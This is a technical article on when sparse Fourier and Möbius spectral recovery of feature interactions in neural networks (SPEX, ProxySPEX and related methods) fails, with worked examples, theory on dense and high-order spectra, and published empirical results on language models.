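# When sparse spectral recovery of feature interactions fails: dense spectra, high-order terms and noise

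## Masked queries, interactions and the Fourier spectrum

Sparse spectral recovery is a family of interpretability methods for finding which combinations of inputs or internal parts drive a neural network's output. The analyst repeatedly removes or replaces parts, records the output each time, and writes the output as a sum of simple terms, one for each possible combination of parts. Because there are too many combinations to measure individually, the methods assume that a few terms account for nearly all of the variation in the output, and that each of those terms involves few parts. When this assumption is false, the methods can still return a short, plausible list of interactions that includes some false interactions and omits some real ones.

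In the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the negative words "never" and "fails" combine to make praise. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the sentence to a version of the language model BERT that scores the sentiment of reviews. The whole sentence scored +0.98, but with "never" blanked out, the score fell to −0.96. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", so their explanations miss the double negative.

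### Features, masks and the value function

A feature is a unit the analyst can mask. Here each word is a feature, so the sentence has n = 6 features. A mask is a string of n bits, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature removed. The mask 110111 removes "never" and keeps the rest. The analyst chooses what replaces a removed feature. In the SPEX experiments, a placeholder token replaced each missing word, and a blur covered each missing patch of an image.

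The value function f takes a mask and returns one number measured on the model. For a classifier, this number is usually a logit, the raw score of a class before the model converts scores into probabilities. For generated text, Kang and colleagues measured how probable the model's original answer remains after part of the prompt is removed. Each query evaluates f on one mask.

In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply this set-up to input features, training examples and internal components, so the features need not be words. Internal components include attention heads, the parallel units in each layer of a language model that move information between positions in the text. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated each head as a feature, set the output of every removed head to zero, and defined f as the resulting accuracy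 of the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice history questions. When the features are training examples, each query requires training a new model on the examples that remain, so the number of queries matters a great deal.

A set of features interacts when its joint effect on f differs from what its smaller parts add up to, and the number of features in the set is the order of the interaction. Orders above two can occur in practice. For example, GPT-4o mini fails about 92% of the time on a trolley problem whose wording makes the right answer obvious, and SPEX traced the failure to a fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with synonyms barely helped, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. Research on model components has often left out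 such higher-order terms. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) points out that many methods that switch off components assume their effects simply add, and that three strong pairwise links can come from one three-way effect or from three unrelated pairs.

### Parity functions and their coefficients

The simple terms in the sum are parity functions. The parity function on a set S equals +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the features in S, and −1 when it keeps an odd number. Write |S ∩ m| for the number of features of S that mask m keeps. Then every value function, without exception, has exactly one expansion of the form

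$$f(m)=\sum_{S}F(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap m|}$$

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets of features. The weight F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S, also called a Walsh-Hadamard coefficient, and the full list of weights is the spectrum of f. (This formula, from coefficients back to values, is the inverse transform.) The forward transform goes from values to coefficients:

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{m}(-1)^{|S\cap m|}f(m)$$

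Multiplying f by one parity function and averaging over all masks removes every coefficient except the wanted one, because parity functions on different sets are orthogonal. O'Donnell (2014) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that the product of the parity functions on S and T is the parity function on the features that belong to exactly one of the two sets. The average of that product over all masks is zero unless S = T. The cancellation needs all the masks, or a fair random sample of them, and many later failures occur because the analyst has neither.

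Three features are few enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Take "never", "fails" and "impress", with invented scores that keep the arithmetic easy:

| Mask | Words kept | f |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
| 100 | never | −2 |
| 010 | fails | −4 |
| 001 | impress | 2 |
| 110 | never, fails | 4 |
| 101 | never, impress | 0 |
| 011 | fails, impress | −2 |
| 111 | all three | 6 |

For each set S, add up f over the masks that keep an even number of its words, subtract the total over the masks that keep an odd number, and divide by eight:

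| Set S | Even total | Odd total | F(S) | F(S)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| never | −4 | 8 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| fails | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| impress | −2 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| never, fails | 12 | −8 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| never, impress | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f. The pair "never, fails" has the largest coefficient. Three coefficients are zero because "impress" adds 2 to the score regardless of the other words, so it interacts with none of them.

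Keeping a single word makes its parity function −1, so a word that raises the score on average has a negative coefficient. Keeping "never" raises the score by 3 on average (−2 times −1.5) and keeping "fails" raises it by 1, even though each word on its own lowers it. The real sentence gave the same misleading pair of positive word scores. Swapping 0 and 1 flips the sign of every odd-order coefficient, so comparing signs between papers requires knowing which bit means "kept" in each. The SPEX paper uses S for the replaced features in one paragraph and for the kept ones in the next.

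The squares in the last column are energies. Parseval's identity ties them to the values of f:

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_m f(m)^2=\sum_S F(S)^2$$

In the example both sides equal 10. The empty set contributes the squared average, 0.25, and the remaining 9.75 is the variance of f when each feature is independently kept or masked with probability 1/2. All of the variance is therefore divided among the nonempty sets of features. A spectrum is sparse when a few coefficients hold nearly all the energy, and dense when the energy is spread over very many. The order of a coefficient is the size of its set, so a spectrum can also be low-order or high-order, which is a separate property from sparsity. For example, a single parity function on fifty features has only one nonzero coefficient, and its order is fifty.

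Some papers describe interactions with AND terms instead. The Möbius coefficient I(T) is the weight of a term that is active only when the mask keeps every feature in T, and f(m) is the sum of the weights of all active terms. Its formula, with f(S) for the value of f when exactly the features in S remain, is

$$I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}f(S)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}F(S)$$

For "never, fails" this gives 4 + 2 + 4 + 0 = 10, the jump in score that neither word produces alone.

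### Recovering a spectrum from few queries

The forward transform needs all 2^n values of f. That means 64 queries for six words and about a trillion for forty, which would take some 35 years at a thousand queries a second. Just three layers of Llama-3.1-8B have 96 attention heads, which makes roughly 8 × 10^28 masks. For an arbitrary f, no method can compute the transform with fewer queries, because each query determines only one of 2^n independent values.

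Estimating a single coefficient, however, takes few queries. F(S) is an average over masks, and a random sample of masks estimates an average well, as de Wolf explains in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008). With N random masks, the variance of the estimate is the energy of all the other coefficients divided by N, so the number of features matters only through that energy. The hard part is knowing which coefficients to estimate. Among 100 features there are about 79 million sets of five or fewer. Butler and colleagues say a SPEX run at that size and order takes around 20,000 queries, which leaves some 4,000 unknowns for every equation. Such a system has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity can single one out, because 20,000 equations can be plenty if only a few hundred of the unknowns differ noticeably from zero.

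Three methods for finding those few recur in the literature. SPEX chooses its masks using a design from error-correcting codes, so that a decoder can work out which feature set dominates each measured sum. The LASSO, a form of penalised regression, fits coefficients for a list of candidate sets, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that pushes most of them to exactly zero. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the masked outputs and computes the spectrum from the trees. In the paper's tests, it needed about a tenth of the queries SPEX needs for equally good predictions.

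The coefficients are often converted into other scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes how ProxySPEX converts them into other interaction scores, and Kang and colleagues give similar conversions for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among single features. Errors in the spectrum carry over into the converted scores. For instance, the Möbius formula above adds up the coefficients of every set containing T, so one false fifth-order coefficient changes the AND scores of all 32 subsets of its five features, including the empty set.

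### The surrogate and its score

Whatever the method, the product is a small collection K of feature sets with estimated coefficients F̂(S). Put back into the inverse transform, they give a function that can stand in for the model:

$$\hat f(m)=\sum_{S\in K}\hat F(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap m|}$$

This is the surrogate. Its faithfulness, R², is the share of the variance of f that it predicts:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_m\left(f(m)-\hat f(m)\right)^2}{\sum_m\left(f(m)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

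Here f̄ is the average of f over all masks. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts f̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Summing over every mask is infeasible, so the SPEX experiments estimated R² from 10,000 random test masks per input, and the ProxySPEX experiments from 1,000.

Parseval's identity also applies to the difference between f and the surrogate, so the numerator is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, up to the factor 2^n. If every coefficient in K is exact and K includes the empty set, then 1 − R² is the tail energy, meaning the energy of everything outside K, as a fraction of the variance. In the three-word example, a surrogate with the average and the three single words has an R² of 3.5/9.75, or about 0.36. It predicts +0.5 for "fails" and "impress" without "never", but the true score is −2. Adding the one missing pair raises R² to 1.

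Published R² values are not all computed the same way. The 2024 Möbius paper divides by the sum of f² without first subtracting the average, which matches the definition above only when f averages zero. If the outputs stay close to a large constant, a surrogate that always predicts that constant will score close to 1 on the uncentred version.

### Four ways to fail

Kang and colleagues warn that "without an underlying sparse structure, SPEX can fail." Butler and colleagues similarly warn that ProxySPEX's interactions may misrepresent the model when the trees fit it poorly. Recovery can fail in four ways, and several can occur at once.

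1. Coefficients merge. Suppose every mask in the three-word example keeps "never" and "fails" together or removes them together. The parity functions of the two words then agree on every query, and the data contain only the sum of their coefficients, −1.5 − 0.5 = −2, with no way to split it. The pair's 2.5 meanwhile disappears into the average.

2. Spurious coefficients appear. The list includes a set whose true coefficient is zero or negligible, because energy that belongs to other sets has ended up on it.

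3. Real interactions go missing. Their coefficients may be too small to stand out from the rest, or their order may exceed what the method looks for. The published SPEX settings put that ceiling at roughly five features.

4. The surrogate predicts the model badly and nobody notices. A list of feature sets with numbers beside them has the same format at an R² of 0.2 as at 0.95, and an analyst who reads only the list cannot tell which one it is.

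## Functions with dense or high-order spectra, and what produces them

A few functions whose spectra have exact formulas show how far sparsity and low order can come apart:

| Function | Non-zero Fourier coefficients | Variance at order five or below | Non-zero Möbius coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 features | 1 | 0% | 1,024 |
| AND of 10 features | 1,024 | 62% | 1 |
| OR of 10 features | 1,024 | 62% | 1,023 |
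| Majority of 11 features | 1,024 | 85% | 1,025 |
| A bent function of 10 features | 1,024 | 62% | 32 |

### A small catalogue

A parity of ten features has the sparsest spectrum a non-constant function can have, but a search limited to interactions of at most five features returns only the function's average. A search limited to pairs can do worse, by attributing a higher-order effect to pairs. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that, for a parity of three features, some standard pair scores are exactly zero, while others, including the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of plus or minus 1/4.

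An AND of k features equals 1 when the mask keeps all k and 0 otherwise. Write χ_i for the parity function on feature i alone, which is −1 when the mask keeps that feature. The AND is then a product of k factors, and multiplying them out gives one term for every subset:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1-\chi_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S|}\chi_S$$

For k = 10, that makes 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. Their total variance is about 0.001, because only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten features. Missing an isolated large AND therefore barely lowers a surrogate's R². However, the unmasked input, which analysts usually want to explain, is one of the rare masks that activate the AND. A surrogate can predict outputs on random masks almost perfectly and still be wrong about the original prompt by the full weight of the AND.

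An OR equals 1 when the mask keeps at least one of the k features. It is 1 minus the AND of the negated inputs, so its coefficients on the non-empty sets have the same size as an AND's, 2^−k.

Majority equals +1 when the mask keeps more than half of the features and −1 otherwise. Its even-order coefficients are all zero. For odd k, O'Donnell gives the share of energy at order k, when the number of features is large, as

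$$W^k\to\frac{4}{\pi k\,2^k}\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}$$

The share of energy is 2/π, or about 64%, at order one, then 11% at order three and 5% at order five. The tail falls slowly, with about 21% of the energy above order five and about 10% above order 25. With 101 features, each single-feature coefficient is about 0.08. The order-three energy is divided among 166,650 triples, so each has a coefficient of about 0.0008. Singling out one triple would be misleading anyway, since all of them are alike.

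If the 2^n outputs are independent coin flips, the energy spreads almost evenly over all sets. With 20 features, there are about a million coefficients with a typical size of 0.001, and the sets of five or fewer features hold about 2% of the energy. A bent function has coefficients of exactly equal size, but it need not look random. One example divides ten features into five pairs, starts from 1, and multiplies by −1 for each pair in which the mask keeps both features. This simple rule produces 1,024 coefficients that are all plus or minus 1/32, so a flat spectrum does not prove that the model does anything complicated.

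Density also depends on which simple terms make up the expansion. For a parity of n features, F(S) is 1 on the full set and 0 elsewhere, and the Möbius formula turns this into

$$I(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\quad\text{for every subset } T$$

Written in AND terms, a parity of ten features has weights ranging in size from 1 to 1,024, and on every mask the weights of the active terms sum to +1 or −1. An algorithm for sparse Möbius expansions, such as Kang and colleagues', suits a large AND but cannot recover a large parity. The OR is dense in both the parity and AND expansions. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) uses a third kind of term, active only when the mask removes every feature in its set. In this expansion the OR needs only two coefficients, because it equals 1 minus the term for removing all the features. Wendler and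 colleagues stress that sparsity in the parity expansion does not imply sparsity in theirs, or the reverse.

### Curved output scales

A model may combine its features in a simple way and then pass the result through a curve. The sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability, is the most common case. For small probabilities it is nearly an exponential, whose effect on the spectrum is easy to calculate. Suppose the underlying score is purely additive, a sum of terms w_i χ_i with no interactions. The exponential of a sum is a product:

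$$e^{\sum_i w_i\chi_i}=\prod_i\left(\cosh w_i+\chi_i\sinh w_i\right)$$

Multiplying out the product gives every set of features a non-zero coefficient, equal to the average output times the product of tanh w_i over the features in the set. With ten features and every w_i = 0.2, about 84% of the variance is still at order one. With the same formula but every w_i = 1, order one holds 6% of the variance and orders above five hold 12%.

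Biologists encounter this problem when they measure how mutations affect a protein. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, simulated it with sequences of eight positions, each in one of two states, which makes 256 sequences. They drew a random score with no interactions above pairwise, multiplied it by 10 and took the exponential. The original score's spectrum had a few large coefficients, while the transformed score's spectrum was dense, with many third-order coefficients absent from the original. Brookes and colleagues chose the exponential because it exaggerates the effect; curves in real protein data look more like sigmoids. They found the same tendency with a sigmoid, a cubic, and a cut-off that gives all low scores the same value, using 200 random scores at each setting of each curve.

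They explain the result with an entropy uncertainty principle. For any list of numbers v, take the squares, divide them by their total, and compute the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$H(v)=-\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\log_2\frac{v_i^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The entropy is low when a few entries dominate the list. If f is the list of outputs on all masks and F the list of coefficients, then

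$$H(f)+H(F)\ \ge\ n$$

Since 2^H works as an effective number of entries, the effective number of masks times the effective number of coefficients is at least 2^n. With 20 features, an output concentrated on about 1,000 masks needs at least about 1,000 coefficients. Curves produce such concentration by stretching some outputs far from the rest. Brookes and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the curve enlarges larger values by a greater factor. Many of the curves they tested concentrated the outputs without meeting that condition.

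The principle gives only a lower bound, so evenly spread outputs do not guarantee a sparse spectrum. A bent function, for example, has outputs of equal magnitude on all masks and still has a flat spectrum. The average can also hide a dense spectrum. An OR equals 1 on every mask but one, so its outputs look widely spread, and the empty set holds nearly all of its energy. Subtracting the average leaves a function concentrated almost entirely on one mask, and the bound forces that function to have a dense spectrum. The same can happen with a probability that stays near 1 under most masks.

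The choice of value function can therefore create interactions. Suppose the logit is −4 without two features and each of them adds 2. On the logit scale they do not interact. The probabilities are 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both, so the pair has an AND effect of 0.28. For generated text, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Accuracy on a single question distorts the model's margin more than a sigmoid does, since it reduces the margin to right or wrong. If the margin is an equally weighted sum over many features and a random mask is as likely to leave the answer right as wrong, accuracy is a majority function, and the order-one share drops from 100% to 64%. Averaging over many questions smooths the step, but accuracy still levels off near chance, much like the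 cut-off in the protein simulations.

A logit, or a log-probability for text, is therefore the safer default. Using it removes only the density that the curve added, and the logit can still contain ORs and thresholds. The extra interactions on the probability scale correctly describe how the probability changes, so someone who cares about the probability may want them. Brookes and colleagues instead fit only the ranking of the outputs, which a rising curve doesn't change.

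### Redundant parts

If any one of k components can do a job alone, the output is an OR of the components and falls only when the mask removes all k. With two components this is harmless, since the coefficients are 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 for each single component and for the pair. With ten, the output falls so rarely under random masks that a recovery will probably not detect it.

A chain of steps that each have a spare is awkward for sparse recovery. For example, a circuit might have five steps with two interchangeable attention heads per step, and work as long as every step keeps at least one head. All 1,024 of its coefficients are non-zero. Among the non-empty sets, the 15 largest coefficients account for about half of the variance, the next 90 for about a third, and the other 918 for the rest. Only about 1% of the variance lies above order five, so a search up to that order would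 cover nearly all of the variance but still face hundreds of terms.

OR-like and AND-like combinations of attention heads occur together in a small, well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Aghilar and colleagues studied ten heads on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ran all 1,024 masks, replacing the output of each removed head with its average. For every pair of heads, they recorded the largest departure from additivity in each direction (redundancy and synergy) over all settings of the other eight. A head that detects repeated words and an "induction" head, which continues repeated patterns, were substitutes, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. The induction head and the heads that suppress the repeated name were complementary, with an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. Because these scores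 are extremes over all settings, they do not measure a pair's share of energy.

Wendler and colleagues describe the same structure in shopping. In their example, a tablet and a laptop are worth 2 each but only 2 together, because one substitutes for the other, while a tablet and its pen are worth more together than apart. They also note a harder case. When the output depends on the strongest item present and the items all differ in strength, the parity expansion is dense. Backup components of unequal strength would behave this way.

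### Thresholds, counts and half-empty prompts

A model that counts evidence and switches its answer past some number computes something like a majority. How high the order can rise in such cases depends on the average sensitivity, which for an output of ±1 is the average number of features that would flip it if the mask changed them one at a time. O'Donnell relates it to the spectrum:

$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\sum_S |S|\,F(S)^2$$

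For a ±1 output that averages zero, average sensitivity equals the average order of the energy. Among monotone functions, where restoring a feature can never push the output down, majority has the largest average sensitivity, about √(2n/π), or roughly 8 for 100 features. Thresholds can therefore give a spectrum a long tail, but a function of 100 features cannot concentrate its energy near order 100 if each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. Words in a text can push the score either way. In "never fails", restoring "never" raises or lowers the score depending on whether "fails" is present.

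The masks themselves may add to the density. A random mask over 100 words nearly always keeps between 35 and 65 of them, so the spectrum mostly describes how the model handles prompts with about half their words missing. The model has seen little such text. Its output may depend on which surviving words happen to end up next to each other, or it may stay constant until most of the prompt is restored, in which case the variation is confined to few masks and the uncertainty principle applies. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Aghilar and colleagues point out that the values filled in for removed features define what an interaction score measures. On simulated tabular data, changing those values typically moved their scores by less than 10% and left the ranking of features stable. That stability may not carry over to prompts with half their words missing, which are a much stranger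 input than a table with resampled columns.

### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

There is a theoretical reason to expect transformers not to learn the highest-order functions in the catalogue. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) starts from the fact that attention averages over positions. Without amplification, changing one of n input bits changes the result at other positions by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, whereas the parity of all n bits must flip every time. The amplification can come from large weights or from layer normalisation, which divides activations by their standard deviation and so magnifies small differences when that deviation is tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that the two together must grow at least in proportion to as(f)/√(n log n), where as(f) is the function's average sensitivity. This requirement keeps rising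 with input length for parity, whose average sensitivity is n, but not for majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n.

When magnification is strong, a tiny random change to the parameters alters it, and the network's sensitivity collapses. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the mean squared change in the output after such a parameter change. For long inputs and a wide network, they show that sharpness is at least about as(f)/(2n), or as(f)/n if the outputs are ±1, where as(f) is the function's average sensitivity and n is the input length. The bound approaches 1 for parity, so almost any small parameter change ruins the solution, and training has to find a very small region of parameter space. For functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly than n, the bound approaches 0 as n grows.

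Their experiments fit the theory. In transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. For majority and two simpler functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs of a random ten-bit function. Across all 1,024 inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. This is the most useful result here because it covers inputs the networks never saw in training.

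In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. They suspect that the sensitivity account comes closest to explaining why training on parity fails. Their small transformer could not fit even the training data for parity. On eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, its training accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. The same architecture learned majority on inputs of up to 256 bits. Parity can be learned, however, and Hahn and Rofin obtained 39 successful training runs at 25 bits.

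Little of this transfers directly to one trained model and one masked prompt. The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs, for transformers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike most language models. It concerns which solutions are fragile, and Hahn and Rofin leave open how training moves among them. The model's outputs on the 2^n masked versions of a prompt are a by-product of training on ordinary text, not a function it was trained to compute. The argument about averaging over input positions does not apply when the features are attention heads or training examples.

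Even where the argument applies, it counts only against energy at orders that grow in proportion to n, which is less than a recovery method needs. It does not count against a parity of five features among 100, which has a sensitivity of only 5. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers can learn parities of a few fixed positions, although at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size of 64 or more inputs. The argument is weaker still when a transformer can write out intermediate steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that sharpness then falls greatly, so a value function measured on an answer that follows such reasoning could be far more sensitive.

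A function with low sensitivity can also have a dense spectrum. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes low-sensitivity functions as those with redundant information across the input, and such redundancy produces ORs. By the formula above, an OR of ten features has an average sensitivity of about 0.005, yet all 1,024 of its coefficients are non-zero. Its sensitivity is low only because its output rarely changes. Dividing that sensitivity by the function's variance, which is also very small, gives an average order of five.

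## How sparse trained networks are when their inputs or parts are masked

A trained network could in principle have any of these spectra, so the case for sparsity depends on measurement. In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues write that earlier work and their own experiments establish that "deep-learning based value functions f are sparse and low degree". The evidence comes from short inputs, where researchers queried every mask, and longer inputs, where they recovered a surrogate from a sample of masks.

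### Every mask of a short input

With about 20 features, an analyst can query all of the roughly one million masks and compute the whole spectrum without a recovery algorithm. In the 2024 Möbius paper, Kang and colleagues did this for boosted trees that diagnose breast cancer, a BERT model that scores sentiment, and a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions, with ten inputs each. A few thousand AND terms brought R² close to 1 in all three tasks, and low-order terms were enough in nearly all cases.

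This is better evidence for low order than for sparsity. A sum of AND terms with at most t features each is also a sum of parity functions with at most t features each, so the Fourier spectrum is low order too. It can have many more terms, though, because one AND term of order t expands into 2^t parity functions. A few thousand terms is under 1% of the roughly one million subsets of 20 features, but only 6,196 of those subsets have four or fewer features, and a function that used most of those 6,196 would fit the published result. The boosted trees add little evidence, because a tree that checks at most d features on any path cannot contain an interaction above order d.

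Three studies from 2026 enumerate masks for much larger models. All three use AND terms together with OR terms.

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose ten meaningful words in each prompt and ran all 1,024 masks of those words, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. The value function was the log-odds of one target token. They report that a prompt usually has 50 to 150 interactions, and the sorted strengths drop steeply towards zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the same range in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a fine-tuning study of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

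*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the largest in this section, on multiple-choice questions. The features were the words of the question and its options. The strongest 3% or 5% of the AND and OR terms reproduced the outputs on all 2^n masks of n words, with an error that Qin and colleagues plot and call "minimal". Their example question has 13 words, which gives 8,192 masks and 16,384 possible terms, so 3% is about 490 terms.

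A short list of AND and OR terms can describe a modern language model's response to masking about ten words. Several features of these studies make it hard to conclude from this that the response has a sparse Fourier spectrum.

The full set of terms matches the outputs exactly for any function, even a random one, so the match is evidence of sparsity only if it holds after discarding the weak terms. The researchers also choose the expansion to be sparse. They split each output into an AND part and an OR part, with one adjustable number per mask, and set those numbers to minimize the total size of the terms. Lou and colleagues also let each output shift by up to 1% of the gap between the outputs for the full prompt and the fully masked one. This is a reasonable way to look for a compact description, but an AND or OR of many inputs counts as one term in it and is still dense in the Fourier expansion.

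The choice of features also helps keep the spectrum sparse. When only ten words vary and the rest of the prompt is fixed, a random mask removes about five words. This avoids the half-empty prompts that SPEX and ProxySPEX produce, which are one suspected source of dense spectra.

Lou and colleagues and Qin and colleagues also cite a theorem by Ren and colleagues that networks encode few interactions. The theorem assumes three things:

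1. The network has no interactions above some order.
2. On average, the output rises as the mask keeps more words.
3. The average output does not drop too steeply as words are removed. With a fraction r of the words left, it must keep at least a share r^p of its value, for some fixed p.

The first assumption takes for granted half of what an analyst would like to know. The invented scores for "never", "fails" and "impress" violate the second and third, because their average relative to the empty mask is −1.3 with one word kept, 0.7 with two and 6 with all three. The third assumption also rules out an output that stays flat until most of the prompt is unmasked. The theorem therefore proves sparsity only for networks that avoid some of the main causes of density, and an analyst still has to check whether a given model and prompt avoid them.

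High-order terms do appear in the enumerations. Qin and colleagues grouped the strong interactions by order, and the highest-order group contains those involving more than two thirds of the words. They then changed only the formatting around the question, such as capital letters and colons. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the strong interactions switched sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two, and the high-order ones changed most. In one example, the weight of "lay, eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

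Some of this instability may come from how AND weights are calculated. A weight of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so if formatting shifted every output independently by a similar amount, the weight's typical change would be 2 times that amount at order two and 32 times at order ten. Kang and colleagues say this amplification is why their earlier Möbius algorithm fails in practice and why SPEX uses parity functions.

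The order of the interactions also depends on training. Zhang and colleagues found that within about the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning removes many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects cancel. Similar interactions then appear as training continues, so a measurement on one checkpoint may not hold for a later checkpoint of the same model.

### SPEX on longer inputs

The SPEX paper has the fullest published figures for inputs too long for every masking to be tested. Its sentiment task used DistilBERT, a small 2019 model, on film reviews, with words as features. DROP consists of questions about a paragraph that require counting, adding or sorting, again with words as features. HotpotQA consists of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features. For DROP and HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 3 billion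 parameters, at reduced numerical precision.

The linear column below gives the better result from LIME and Banzhaf values, two methods that assign one weight to each feature. The next column gives the result from the Faith-Banzhaf index, a regression on every set of features up to a fixed order, at the highest order that Kang and colleagues could run. The last column gives the average number of coefficients that SPEX recovered.

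| Task | Features | SPEX R² | Linear R² | R² with all sets up to an order | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 370 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) | 209 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | 150 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | 118 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | 100 |
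| Sentiment | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – | 86 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 77 |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | – | 56 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | – | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | 57 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 96 |
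| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

SPEX beats the linear methods in every row, so interactions clearly matter. The gain is largest on short HotpotQA inputs, where SPEX more than doubles R². On the two longest groups of DROP paragraphs, R² rises by only 0.04 and 0.07, and about half of the variance stays unexplained.

The sentiment results are the strongest evidence for sparsity, but they come from the smallest model and the simplest task. On the two question-answering tasks, R² exceeds 0.7 in only one of nine rows. The paper's closed model, GPT-4o mini, appears only in the trolley case study, where Kang and colleagues list interactions but give no R².

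A perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence of sparsity, because the 370 recovered coefficients are, on average, 37% of all the coefficients such short reviews have. SPEX also had ample data, since its planned number of queries exceeds the number of possible masks for any input of up to 14 features.

These short inputs are more useful for measuring order. A regression on all sets up to order four has at most 1,941 unknowns at 15 features and thousands of masks to fit them, so its R² should be close to the true share of energy up to that order. The two tasks differ a lot:

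| Share of variance up to order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

DistilBERT's sentiment score is low-order on these inputs. For the question-answering model on HotpotQA, about a sixth of the energy lies above order four, even with at most 15 features. That is only a little less than the 21% for the majority function on 11 features, whose tail falls slowly. The model figures are averages over a few dozen inputs, and some questions may have much more energy above order four.

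### What the unexplained share consists of

The variance that SPEX leaves unexplained could come from a dense tail of coefficients, a modest number of large coefficients that the method missed, or noise in the outputs. Each requires a different response, and R² alone is not enough to distinguish them.

On HotpotQA inputs of 16–31 sentences, regression on all sets of up to three features reached 0.72 and SPEX reached 0.67. At 32–63 sentences, regression on only single features and pairs reached 0.59 and SPEX reached 0.57. So some of the energy that SPEX missed was low-order, and another method could recover it with the same number of masks. It is less clear whether that energy was also sparse, because the regression spreads its weight over hundreds or thousands of sets.

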